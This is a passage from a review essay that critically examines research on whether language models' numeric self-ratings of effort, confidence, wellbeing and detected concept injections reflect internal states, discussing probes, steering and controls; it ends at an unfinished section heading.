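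After controlling for difficulty, little evidence remains that the ratings reflect anything specific to the model, but this doesn't prove that they come from the question's appearance. A model that measured its own effort would report more of it on hard questions, so controlling for difficulty also removes some of the real signal. Claude Opus 4.7 is also a strong model and may notice difficulties that go well beyond the question's appearance.

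Models of very different ability also rank tasks similarly by effort, as one would expect if they had all learned the same associations from human text. Bhattacharyya and colleagues ranked the tasks by each model's average effort rating and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement. On standard tasks, W was 0.83 for effort and 0.57 for confidence.

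Larger models reported less effort on the same tasks (the correlation with size was −0.45 on standard tasks and −0.25 on hard ones). The researchers take this as a sign that effort ratings depend on the model as well as the task. However, self-esteem ratings had the strongest correlation with size, at −0.54, and few people would conclude that larger models have lower self-esteem. Models of different sizes also differ in their training, which could change how they use any of these scales.

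Effort may not be a separate quantity from confidence. In most of the larger models, a factor analysis grouped effort with confidence, ability and understanding, with higher effort ratings tending to accompany lower ratings of the other three. An effort rating could therefore be mostly a reversed confidence rating, and might depend on the same evaluation that Gemma stores after its answer.

### Reasoning length as a measure of effort

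Token count is the most literal measure of a model's effort. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) tested whether it behaves like effort in people. They gave six kinds of reasoning problem to GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, two open reasoning models from OpenAI, and compared the length of the models' reasoning with how long people took on the same problems. The correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 within the individual kinds of problem and was about 0.89 across the six kinds.

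People tend to solve arithmetic problems more slowly when they involve a third number, two-digit numbers instead of one-digit ones, or a carry. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models also produced longer reasoning for the harder version. This is hard to explain if the models produce a fixed amount of text for every problem, although critics cited by Hu and Wang point out that such models write at length even about 2 + 2.

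GPT-OSS has low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. Hu and Wang found that the setting barely changed how much the models wrote on arithmetic, and concluded that it sets an upper limit and doesn't control how much reasoning each problem gets. Their other main conclusion is that the length of the reasoning correlates with human response times equally well at every setting. This conclusion is weak, because a setting that hardly changes the length of the reasoning has little chance to change the correlation.

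The reasoning-effort setting does affect accuracy on harder problems. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) found that raising it from low to high increased GPT-OSS-20B's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 86.6% to 92.0%. This is consistent with the setting acting as a limit that easy problems never reach.

They also argue that reasoning length reflects how hard people find a problem rather than how likely the model is to fail. Their results don't clearly separate the two, because the model wrote more both on problems that people find hard and on problems it tended to get wrong. To separate them, one would need to compare problems that the model solves equally often but that differ in how hard people find them.

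Effort ratings don't follow token count closely. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' data, the correlation between effort ratings and response length was 0.14 on standard tasks and 0.10 on hard ones, compared with 0.29 and 0.13 for prompt length. Response length here means the length of the response text, not the number of reasoning tokens a model may produce first. Still, the low correlations make it unlikely that the ratings are simply a count of visible output.

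### Signals of difficulty and success

A model's effort ratings can depend on an internal estimate of difficulty only if the model has one. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) looked for such an estimate in 60 models by training linear probes on activations at the end of the prompt, before the models had written anything.

Their difficulty scores come from item response theory, which places people and questions on one scale. In its simplest form, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

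P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Fitting this to many people's answers gives each question a difficulty b. The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty scores based on students' answers to problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the scores were based on other language models' answers, and the best correlation was 0.58.

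Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode human difficulty better than model difficulty. But they compared the two on different sets of problems, and school arithmetic may vary less in difficulty. Also, the correlations for human difficulty on the AMC problems were 0.82 to 0.84 even in models with half a billion to a billion parameters, which have little chance of solving many of those problems. So the signal seems to reflect the kind of problem, and can be present whether or not the model can solve it.

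Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues made a fairer comparison by predicting both kinds of difficulty for the same AMC problems. They measured model difficulty by how often the model solved each problem over repeated attempts. They also trained a simple predictor on the words of each problem. The table shows rank correlations.

| Target and predictor | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
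|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, activations | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, words alone | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's own success, activations | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Model's own success, words alone | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

Human difficulty is again easier to decode than the model's own success, though the problem's wording alone accounts for much of it. The model's success is even harder to decode when it reasons for longer, which may be partly due to how success was measured. GPT-OSS attempted each problem only five times, so its success rate could take only six values, and as the model gets better, more problems have a rate of 100%.

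There is good evidence that a model's activations carry some information about its chances of answering correctly. A probe on Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B predicted whether the model's most probable answer to a mathematics problem would be right with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for predictions from the words alone. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe also predicted failures on the AMC problems better than the human difficulty scores did. But on programming problems, the probe for one DeepSeek model did slightly worse than predictions from the words alone (0.81 against 0.83).

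The success signal is plausibly what an ability rating should reflect, since the rating is meant to describe how well the model can solve the task. But like the correctness probes, a probe for success may combine features that the model never uses to estimate its chances. These signals also exist before the model starts its answer, so they can't be a record of effort it has already made. At most, they could be a forecast of effort, which the model later reports as if it had measured the effort afterward.

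### Steering difficulty, effort and capability

Lugoloobi and Russell also steered Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B along its difficulty direction. Steering towards "easy" made its answers shorter and more accurate and led it to write more code. Steering towards "hard" made the answers longer and mostly less accurate. In their main example, the unsteered model repeated one word until it reached its length limit, while the model steered towards "easy" solved the problem. So part of the improvement may come from breaking such loops. A direction unrelated to difficulty might also do this, and Lugoloobi and Russell describe no comparison with random directions.

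In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) changed individual attention heads instead. They trained a probe on human difficulty ratings and found heads in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B that raised the probe's prediction ("hard" heads) or lowered it ("easy" heads). When they doubled the output of the hard heads and nearly switched off the easy ones, the predicted difficulty of the easiest problems rose from 2.7 to 3.8. This increase was close to guaranteed, because they had chosen the heads for their effect on this probe.

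A later test using a probe trained on separate data was less successful. The intervention meant to make problems look easier lowered Qwen's predicted difficulty by 0.14, but changing randomly chosen heads lowered it by 0.37. The results were clearer for two other models. The effects on output length were also inconsistent. In one experiment, pushing Qwen towards "hard" shortened its answers by 3% to 15%, the opposite of what Lugoloobi and Russell found. In another, pushing it towards "easy" shortened them by 108 tokens on average. If both directions can shorten the output, the intervention may mostly be disturbing the model.

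*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) seems to come closest to finding an effort signal. It reports directions for six "functional metacognitive states", including computational effort and self-assessed capability. Probes identified both with up to 100% accuracy, and steering along the directions changed the length and accuracy of answers.

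The labels, however, come from instructions in the prompt. For effort, one version of each prompt began "Answer immediately. Give only the final answer", and the other instructed the model to take its time and show its reasoning. For capability, one version described the model as "a mathematical expert with years of experience" and the other as "a small model that often makes mistakes". The probes learned to distinguish these versions, so the effort direction represents an instruction to be brief and the capability direction represents the prompt's description of the model, and neither needs to involve any measurement of effort or ability.

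A probe for these labels only has to detect a fixed phrase, which would explain why the effort probe already had perfect accuracy after the first of 48 layers in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The probes also work on a different set of questions, and Li and colleagues argue from this that they detect more general states. But those questions came with the same phrases, so a phrase detector would work on them too. The accuracies reported for the two largest models are also all multiples of one seventh, as if the test set had contained seven prompts instead of the 80 that the described method implies.

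The headline steering results depend on 16 questions:

| Model and direction | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, capability | 4 of 16 right | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Qwen3 30B, capability | 14 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Qwen3 30B, effort (up means briefer) | 13 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

The paper describes the result in the first row as a rise in accuracy from 25% to 44%. Compared with no steering, the gain is one correct answer, and the larger model didn't show the same effect. The change in length is more convincing, since steering the 30B model towards brevity cut its average answer from 686 words to 491. Steering the other way had almost no effect.

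Li and colleagues never ask a model to rate its effort or capability. They score the capability state by counting features such as headings, formulas and words like "clearly", which measure how confident the style is. So even a large, reliable steering effect would not have shown that the capability direction affects what a model says about its ability.

### Testing whether the ratings depend on these signals

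Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected models' ratings of effort and ability, and the four studies of difficulty, success and steering looked inside the models, but none of these studies did both. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call it an open question whether effort and ability correspond to internal signals, and suggest using probes and interventions to find out.

Researchers could adapt the methods developed for verbal confidence to test whether ratings of effort and ability correspond to anything inside the model. GPT-OSS-20B would be a convenient starting point. Its weights and reasoning are open, Bhattacharyya and colleagues have collected its effort ratings, and probes can decode from its activations both how difficult a task is for humans and whether the model itself succeeds.

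In one part of the test, researchers would change the difficulty signal without changing the text. After the model reads a question and its own answer, they would steer its activations just before the request for a rating. They would need separate directions for how hard a problem is for humans and how likely the model is to solve it. They could build these from problems where the two differ, such as competition problems that students find hard but the model always solves.

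A simple control for steering experiments is to ask for effort and ability ratings in separate runs. Steering towards a signal that the problem is hard should raise the effort rating and lower the ability rating. If it raises both, it is probably just making high numbers more likely. A second control is to steer along a confidence direction. If this changes the effort rating just as much, that rating may only be the inverse of a confidence rating.

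Another part would vary the hidden reasoning while keeping the question and final answer the same. A model often reaches the same answer with short reasoning on one attempt and long reasoning on another. Researchers could place each version before the answer and ask for an effort rating. They should also test the short reasoning padded with irrelevant text to the length of the long one. If the padding raises the rating as much as the extra reasoning does, the rating depends on the token count. If only the extra reasoning raises it, the model is probably responding to the reasoning's content, such as false starts and corrections.

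Finally, a second model would read the same question and answer, once without the first model's hidden reasoning and once with it, and estimate how much effort the first model had spent. A rating that any reader could produce is poor evidence that the model has access to its internal state.

Each explanation of effort ratings predicts a different pattern:

| If effort ratings depend on | Steering human difficulty | Steering the model's own success | Longer hidden reasoning | Second model without the reasoning |
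|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | No change | No change | Rating rises, even with padding | Misses differences caused by length |
| An estimate of the model's own difficulty | Little change | Rating falls as predicted success rises | Little change | Misses cases where the model and people differ |
| A learned association with hard-looking tasks | Rating may rise | No change | No change | Matches the ratings closely |

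The entry for human difficulty in the last row is uncertain because a learned association must also work through activations, and it could use the direction that represents "people find this hard." The effort rating would then depend on an identifiable internal signal, but that signal would be about the task, not anything the model had done.

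## Does asking for a rating change the state being rated?

Asking a model how focused it is can't change the activations from its last reply. But the model generates its rating after processing the question, which produces new activations that may be quite different. The rating could depend on the earlier state, or on one that arises only because the user asked.

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi tested whether asking a model to rate its wellbeing, interest, focus or impulsivity changes that state. They used eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and 100 ten-turn conversations per model. For each state, they read a probe before the rating question and again just before the model answered.

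### What the probes detect

The paper's first versions, titled *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026), reached a more favourable conclusion and describe in detail how to build such probes. Each model answered 20 to 24 neutral questions, such as how photosynthesis works, under two opposing instructions. For wellbeing, one instruction told the model that it was "really, profoundly sad" and the other that it was happy. The probe direction is the difference between the average activations in the two sets of replies. *Don't Ask* also subtracts averages, with the adjustment for variance described earlier.

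To validate each probe, Martorell applied it to 40 short first-person statements, half from each end of the scale. One sad statement describes trudging through a day in which each moment is heavier than the last. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the average scores of the two groups were 1.7 to 3.6 standard deviations apart. The model under study hadn't written these statements, so the probes must detect more than the quirks of its own replies.

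This shows that the probes can distinguish sad language from happy language, or bored from interested, but not that they measure a state of the model, because a model has to represent the mood of a text to continue it. Martorell acknowledges that a probe may pick up a persona or a writing style along with the emotion.

### Before and after the question

The state before the question barely predicted the rating. Where the association was positive and statistically significant, the probe reading taken before the question explained 2.0% of the variance in ratings, and the one taken after it explained 13.6%. The second figure overstates the overall association because it covers only the 19 of 32 combinations of model and state that had a positive and significant association after the question. The later reading may also partly detect the number the model is about to give.

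Asking the question shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A neutral question had a similar effect, so most of the shift probably has little to do with being asked about feelings and comes from measuring at the end of a user's question instead of in the model's own reply.

A question can also shift the state a lot without weakening the link between the earlier state and the rating. Suppose three conversations have probe scores of −1, 0 and 1 before the question, and the question adds 3.1 to each. The new scores of 2.1, 3.1 and 4.1 predict the ratings exactly as well as the old ones. The later scores can predict the ratings better only if the question also changes how the conversations differ from one another. The comparison of 2.0% with 13.6% is therefore more informative than the shift of 3.1 standard deviations.

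Steering gives more direct evidence. Martorell and Bianchi steered the 3-billion-parameter Llama model at only some positions, and the table gives the full results. Each number is how many points a rating moved, on a scale from 0 to 9, between the strongest negative and the strongest positive steering.

| Rating | Everywhere | Only before the question | Only the last reply | From the question onwards |
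|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 1.36 |

Even for focus, the partial exception, steering only the last reply had almost no effect. The model seems to compute these ratings mostly from the question onwards. It may well draw on the earlier conversation, but it makes little use of whatever the probe direction represents there.

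### Does each rating follow its own state?

Across all eight models, steering along a state's direction moved the matching rating the expected way in 25 of 32 cases, compared with about 16 by chance. This does not establish that the focus rating depends on focus, because a direction that made the model more positive about everything would produce the same result.

Martorell and Bianchi therefore checked which of the four probes each rating followed most closely, using the probe readings taken after the question. If the wellbeing rating reflects wellbeing, for example, it should usually follow the wellbeing probe most closely. The matching probe ranked first in 9 of the 32 cases, second in 6, third in 7 and last in 10. Random ranking would put it first in 8 cases on average.

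In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a rise of one standard deviation in the wellbeing probe went with a rise of 0.67 standard deviations in the *focus* rating. The same rise in the focus probe went with a rise of 0.03 standard deviations in that rating.

A less strict test, which measures how far the matching probe falls behind the strongest of the other three, found a little specificity. The average shortfall was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled which probe belonged to which rating. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013), but it is small, and none of the four states showed a clear effect on its own.

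Overlap between the probes explained little of the variation in how strongly ratings followed the other states' probes. Overlap would be an innocent explanation, because if the wellbeing and focus probes measured nearly the same thing, it would hardly matter which came first. The correlation between two probes' scores, which is the better measure of overlap, explained 11% of the variation, and the similarity of their directions explained 3%.

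The ratings also correlate with each other differently than the probes do. Ratings of interest and focus had an average correlation of 0.44, while the two probes had a correlation of −0.02 before the question and 0.24 after it. Interest and impulsivity had a slight positive correlation in the ratings (0.11) but a strong negative one in the probes before the question (−0.53). Something pushes several ratings up or down together, perhaps a general impression of how well the conversation is going or a tendency to give certain numbers.

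The paper also compared the self-ratings with ratings of the assistant and of the user in the same conversations. Self-ratings of wellbeing followed the ratings of the assistant more closely than those of the user (0.39 against 0.27, in standard deviations). Self-ratings of focus followed the ratings of the user more closely (0.38 against 0.31), which is odd because they are supposed to describe the assistant. A self-rating based on a general impression of the conversation would explain this result.

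The problem may be with the probes and not the ratings. A poor focus probe would do worse than a good wellbeing probe even if the model rated its focus perfectly. We can't tell which from these results, since nobody has an independent measure of how focused a language model is.

In both the Llama and Gemma families, the average association between the ratings and the state before the question hardly changed with model size. The ratings became less alike in larger models, but not consistently more specific to their own probes. In Gemma, the wellbeing rating was most strongly associated with its own probe at 1 billion parameters, but with a different probe at 27 billion.

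### Why the first versions reached a different conclusion

Martorell originally concluded that numeric self-reports were "a viable, complementary tool" for tracking a model's internal states. The main experiments used the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 40 conversations on everyday topics, such as meal planning and burnout, in which another model played the user.

The ratings themselves barely varied. Across the 40 conversations, the model used on average between 1.1 and 3.9 different numbers per turn, depending on the state. Martorell therefore calculated an expected rating from the probabilities of all ten digits:

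E = Σ_i i · P(i), for i from 0 to 9

If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, it outputs 7, but its expected rating is 7.4. The rank correlation between these expected ratings and the probe's average score over the model's last reply ranged from 0.40 for focus to 0.76 for interest. The probe explained 12% to 54% of the variance in the expected ratings. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it explained over 90% of the variance for interest.

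All these probe readings were taken before the question, the same point at which *Don't Ask* later found 2.0%, so a difference in timing can't explain the low figure.

Turn number doesn't seem to explain why the earlier correlation between ratings and probe scores disappeared. If both rise as a conversation goes on, they will correlate across all the turns even if they are otherwise unrelated, so *Don't Ask* adjusts for turn number. But the earlier result doesn't return when the adjustment is dropped, and the first version had already found correlations of 0.26 to 0.65 within the first turn alone.

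Some of the early figures were inflated. The variance explained came from fitting the best curve that never falls and scoring it on the same data, a method by which even random directions explained 3% to 11%. The claim that introspection improves with model size also relied on averages that excluded two cases in which steering had moved the rating the wrong way. Those averages were 12%, 37% and 61% of variance explained for the three Llama sizes. Including the two cases changes them to about 9%, 37% and 46%.

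A more serious problem with that exclusion is that it can make the ratings look more accurate than they are. Martorell treated a reversed steering effect as a sign that the probe might be bad, and proposed this as a general way to validate probes. But if researchers discard a probe whenever the rating fails to follow it, only probes that agree with the ratings will remain. *Don't Ask* instead counts all 32 cases.

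None of this accounts for rank correlations as high as 0.76. The two versions also differ in their conversations and in how the probes were built, and *Don't Ask* doesn't mention the earlier result. The cause of the drop in the association is unknown, but applying the old probes to the new conversations, and the new probes to the old ones, would narrow it down.

The change in the paper's conclusion is easier to trace, because it also rests on two new tests. The first version steered the model throughout, including while it read the question and chose the rating, and took the effect as proof that the rating depended on the model's state in the conversation. The first new test steered the model at separate positions and showed that nearly all of the effect came from the question onwards. The second checked whether a different probe predicted the rating better, which the first version had not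 done. Even if the old correlations had survived, the results of these two tests would have undermined the original interpretation.

The first version's claim that steering can improve introspection has a similar weakness. Steering along the focus direction raised the share of variance in wellbeing ratings explained by the wellbeing probe from 30% to 76%. But it also widened the spread of both the probe scores and the ratings, which raises the share of variance explained even when the relationship between the two is no tighter.

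### Does the question affect confidence in the same way?

The most similar experiment on confidence had the opposite result. In Gemma, steering at the line break after the answer changed the rating, and a probe at the same position explained about 75% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.0% for affective states. Confidence ratings therefore seem to depend much more than affective ratings on something the model computed before it was asked for a rating.

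The difference may arise because a confidence rating concerns a particular answer, which is useful to evaluate as soon as it's complete. A model helping someone plan cheap dinners has no similar reason to work out how happy it is. Everyday conversations may also produce little variation in states like happiness, which would keep the correlations low whatever the ratings depend on. Conversations chosen to be upsetting or very dull would be a fairer test.

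The studies used different models, prompts and steering strengths, so the comparison isn't exact. The question can also still affect a confidence rating that draws on the stored signal, because later computations can shift the rating toward high numbers or change it in response to the wording of the request.

To measure how much asking for a confidence rating changes the model's state, researchers could follow the same answer with either a confidence question or a neutral question of equal length, then apply a confidence probe at the last token of each question. If the two probe scores predict the confidence rating about equally well, the question adds little to what the model had already computed. If the score after the confidence question predicts the rating much better, the request prompts much of the evaluation, as it seems to for wellbeing and focus.

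### How much does the form of the request matter?

If a model is asked to rate its confidence after it has answered, any difference between two ratings of that answer must arise after the line break, when the model turns its evaluation into a response.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* found a great deal of disagreement between formats for asking models about their confidence. It tested five Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters on six sets of 500 factual or mathematical questions, which gave 15,000 responses per format. No two formats came close to the rank correlation of 0.60 that the study had set in advance as its minimum.

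| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number from 0 to 100, and one of five labels | 0.13 |
| Number from 0 to 100, and answer or pass | −0.07 |
| One of five labels, and answer or pass | 0.25 |

About 87% of the numerical ratings were 90 or higher. In more than a quarter of those cases, the same model declined to answer when a wrong answer would lose points.

The formats differ in more than wording, although the study describes them as slightly different prompts. Choosing whether to pass is a decision with a penalty attached, and a model could report 90% confidence and still pass out of caution. The correlation threshold of 0.60 was also very hard to reach with ratings this bunched. If a model gave only two ratings, high on 87.5% of questions and low on the rest, and passed on 27% of questions, the correlation couldn't exceed about 0.62 even if it passed every time its rating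 was low. Still, the correlation of −0.07 is far too low for bunching to be the only cause.

These models are small, and the largest effects may not carry over to better ones. The correlation of 0.63 between Gemma 3 27B's two sets of ratings is much higher than anything in the table.

Models' reports also depend on the prompt when researchers create the internal state themselves. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), a model rated how strongly researchers had added a concept's direction to its activations, as weak, moderate, strong or very strong. It was right up to 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But the researchers found that such reports were narrow in scope and depended on the prompt, so a model that succeeds with one question may fail with another.

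*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* reports Brier scores, where lower is better, for the 842 questions that had all three confidence signals. Verbal confidence, taken from the labels, was the least useful signal. It scored 0.171, compared with 0.152 for the probe and 0.147 for agreement among sampled answers. Always stating the models' average accuracy would score 0.202, so the three signals improve on that baseline by about 15%, 25% and 28% respectively.

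Even the 15% may overstate how much the labels reveal about individual answers. The study rescaled each signal separately for every combination of model and question set, so the rescaled values partly reflect how often that model was right on that kind of question. Rescaling raised the correlation between verbal confidence and the probe from 0.09 to 0.83, and the study attributes most of the increase to differences in difficulty between the combinations. Comparing the signals within each combination would show how much the ratings contribute beyond those differences.

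## Could the ratings arise without access to internal states?

Suppose a user shows a second model the question about Australia's capital and the first model's answer, "Canberra", and asks how likely the answer is to be right. The second model might output 90 too. It has no access to the first model's activations, so a rating of 90 doesn't require such access. To show that a self-rating involves privileged access, researchers need evidence that it contains information about the model that a reader couldn't get from the text.

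### The dispute over sampling temperature

Researchers disagree about whether introspection requires privileged access. Comșa and Shanahan counted Gemini's correct judgment of its own sampling temperature as a minimal form of introspection, although they knew the model could not access the setting directly and had to infer it from how odd its writing was.

Comșa and Shanahan accept that a model's report of its sampling temperature can be introspective even if a stranger reading the same sentence would judge the temperature just as well. They draw on a philosophical view that people learn about their own minds in much the same way as they learn about other people's.

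Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, repeated the experiment with more prompts and temperatures. When the prompt asked for a "crazy sentence", the model often reported a high temperature even when it was low. The report followed the style of the text, which depends on the prompt as well as the temperature.

They also tested whether models judge their own temperature better than they judge that of other models, and found no advantage. In principle, a model could have one, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It could notice that its own text contains tokens it had given a low probability, which would suggest a high temperature. Another model has somewhat different probabilities and should be a worse judge of that text. The models showed no sign of using this information.

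Song and colleagues define introspection as a process that gives information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could run with the same amount of compute or less. The limit on compute matters because an observer who could run the model thousands of times would learn a great deal about it. Sampling ten answers and counting how many agree takes far more compute than asking for one rating, so a rating can count as introspective without being more reliable than that method. It would have to be more reliable than the prediction of a similar-sized model that reads the same question and answer. If the third party can also see the activations, the standard is much harder to meet, because a trained probe takes almost no compute to run and often predicts correctness better than the rating does.

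### Can the input alone explain a self-report?

Singh and colleagues consider privileged access necessary but not sufficient for introspection. They also require second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a state that represents something about the model's own processing, such as "my answer was a guess". They compare this to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

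Some accounts of introspection are less demanding. Singh and colleagues mention one in which people answer "do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true, and a model might rate "Canberra" in a similar way. But they address the stronger claim that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their own activations.

They first re-examined a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who sorted short descriptions of everyday actions, some of them unethical, into two classes according to a model's activations along a chosen direction. Ji-An's team then showed the model labelled examples and had it label new ones. The model often succeeded, which the team took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

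However, the model may only have been classifying the text. If the direction comes from a probe for unethical actions, the two classes roughly correspond to "unethical" and "acceptable", and the model can learn that distinction from the examples. Singh and colleagues therefore trained the probe on randomly shuffled labels, which still produces a direction in the activations, but one with no obvious meaning. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level they would have reached by always choosing the more common class.

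A meaningless direction might just be harder to learn from examples, so this control doesn't rule out privileged access by itself. In a more convincing control, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the labels that Ji-An and colleagues had also derived from principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The classifiers used only the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer processes them. They did at least as well as the models, so the task doesn't require anything the later layers compute.

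They found the same problem in a 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which gave models false statements that contradicted facts they had learned, such as "Rome is the capital of France." The study measured how strongly the true and false answers appeared in the activations, sorted each measure into three levels, and had the models predict the level. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

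| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, true answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, true answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Classifier given "France" and "Rome" | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Classifier given "Paris" and "Rome" | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The classifiers had an advantage, since they trained on at least 450 examples while the model saw 30. Their results still show that the input contains the necessary information, which is what they were meant to test. They saw only the embeddings of the two names, not the false statement, and Singh and colleagues suspect that they picked up on how common the names are.

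Some self-reports pass this kind of test. Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Plunkett and colleagues as the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, for example between apartments that differed in five attributes. Each person's choices followed randomly chosen weights, which never appeared in the training data. In separate conversations, the models then rated how heavily they weighed each attribute, so neither common sense nor the text of the conversation could have supplied the answers. The ratings correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind the models' actual choices, while ratings from models without the fine-tuning were unrelated to the fine-tuned models' weights.

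These numerical self-ratings therefore contain information that a reader of the conversation would not have. But they may not come from monitoring a decision as it happens. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuning could have taught the models facts about their own preferences, which the models later recalled.

### Detecting an injected concept

In concept injection, researchers change a model's activations without changing the text. Lindsey adds a vector that represents a concept, such as "bread", and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. Someone reading the conversation can't tell which trials included an injection. *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own* (Space Daily, 2026) reports that Claude Opus detected about one in five injections and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*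 (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms. Detection was strongest when the models answered in the assistant persona that post-training gives them.

Singh and colleagues agree that this design satisfies privileged access, but they doubt that the models detect tampering specifically. In Lindsey's trials, "someone changed my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are either both true or both false. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but used a prompt that repeatedly told the model it was obsessed with a concept. They used open models because only Anthropic can access the internals of the model Lindsey tested.

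When Gemma 3 27B had to choose between "injection" and "no injection", it never reported an injection on normal trials. It reported one on 10.9% of trials with a real injection and on 48.5% of trials with an odd prompt. The choice is somewhat unfair, because a prompt that tells a model to think about sushi constantly could reasonably pass for an injected thought. Singh and colleagues therefore also offered a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. These are Llama 3.1 70B's answers with one of the two wordings they tried:

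| What the researchers did | Model answers "nothing" | Model answers "injection" | Model answers "prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Used an odd prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama answered "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after an odd prompt, mostly because it reported anything unusual less often after odd prompts. When it reported something unusual, it answered "injection" 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% of the time after an odd prompt. These results varied a lot between concepts. With the other wording, its answers were close to chance.

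The choice of layer may have made injections hard to tell apart from changes to the input. The researchers searched for the layer and strength at which each model detected injections best, and for Llama 70B the best layer was layer 2 of 80. The model has barely begun to process the text at that point, so an injection there is much like a change to the input. A model might be better at identifying changes to its later computations.

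### The strongest reply

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* gives the best evidence that models can detect a specific internal change. Each prompt lists ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must answer with the label of the affected word, or "none" if there was no injection. Only the first token of its answer counts, so it can't use its own output as a clue. The table shows averages across six kinds of label, except for results marked as using digits.

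| Model | Finds the right word | Finds the right word, digits | Random direction, digits | Answers "none" correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 48.3% | 0.8% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.9% | 84.2% | 0.0% | 87.8% |

Choosing one of the ten words at random would be right 10% of the time. Injecting random directions of the same length almost never led the models to the right word, and the models reported an injection no more often than when there was none. The researchers also put the concept word into the list as ordinary text, and the models picked it out at most 11% of the time. So general sensitivity to large disturbances or odd words can't explain the results.

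The comparison with random directions somewhat favors the models, because the researchers screened a large vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts that the models located best, but didn't select the random directions. Choosing the best random directions might have narrowed the gap for Llama, but hardly for Gemma, whose accuracy was 0.00% across 600 random directions.

The injected vectors were also large, at three to six times the length of the activations they changed. When Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma's confidence, they added vectors at most 15% as long as the activations. A model that detects the larger injections may not detect the much smaller differences between a firm answer and a guess.

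The study traced the reports to two groups of attention heads. Thirty-two "gate" heads in the middle layers affect whether the model reports an injection, while one or two "router" heads in a later layer affect which word it names. The router heads draw on the token just after the affected word, much as Gemma's confidence rating draws on the line break after its answer.

When the researchers reset the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection, the share of "none" answers rose from 38% to 82% in Qwen and from 24% to 81% in Gemma. The share remained high, at 76% in Qwen and 74% in Gemma, when they gave the router heads their outputs from a run with an injection. The researchers take this as indirect evidence that the models meet Lindsey's criterion of metacognitive representation, because information about the injection's location isn't enough to produce a report.

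An ordinary search might work the same way. A model asked which of ten words, if any, is a fruit also has to determine whether there is one and where it is. Researchers could test whether the gate heads also handle such questions. If they do, the circuit is probably a general mechanism for finding items in a list. If they respond only to internal changes, that would strengthen the case for self-monitoring.

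The disagreement is partly about definitions. In the mechanistic study, detecting an internal anomaly counts as introspection if the influence stays internal and the model doesn't translate the anomaly directly into an answer. Singh and colleagues require the model to represent the anomaly as a fact about its own processing, and they concede that even passing their three-way test wouldn't establish this.

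### A null result and a review

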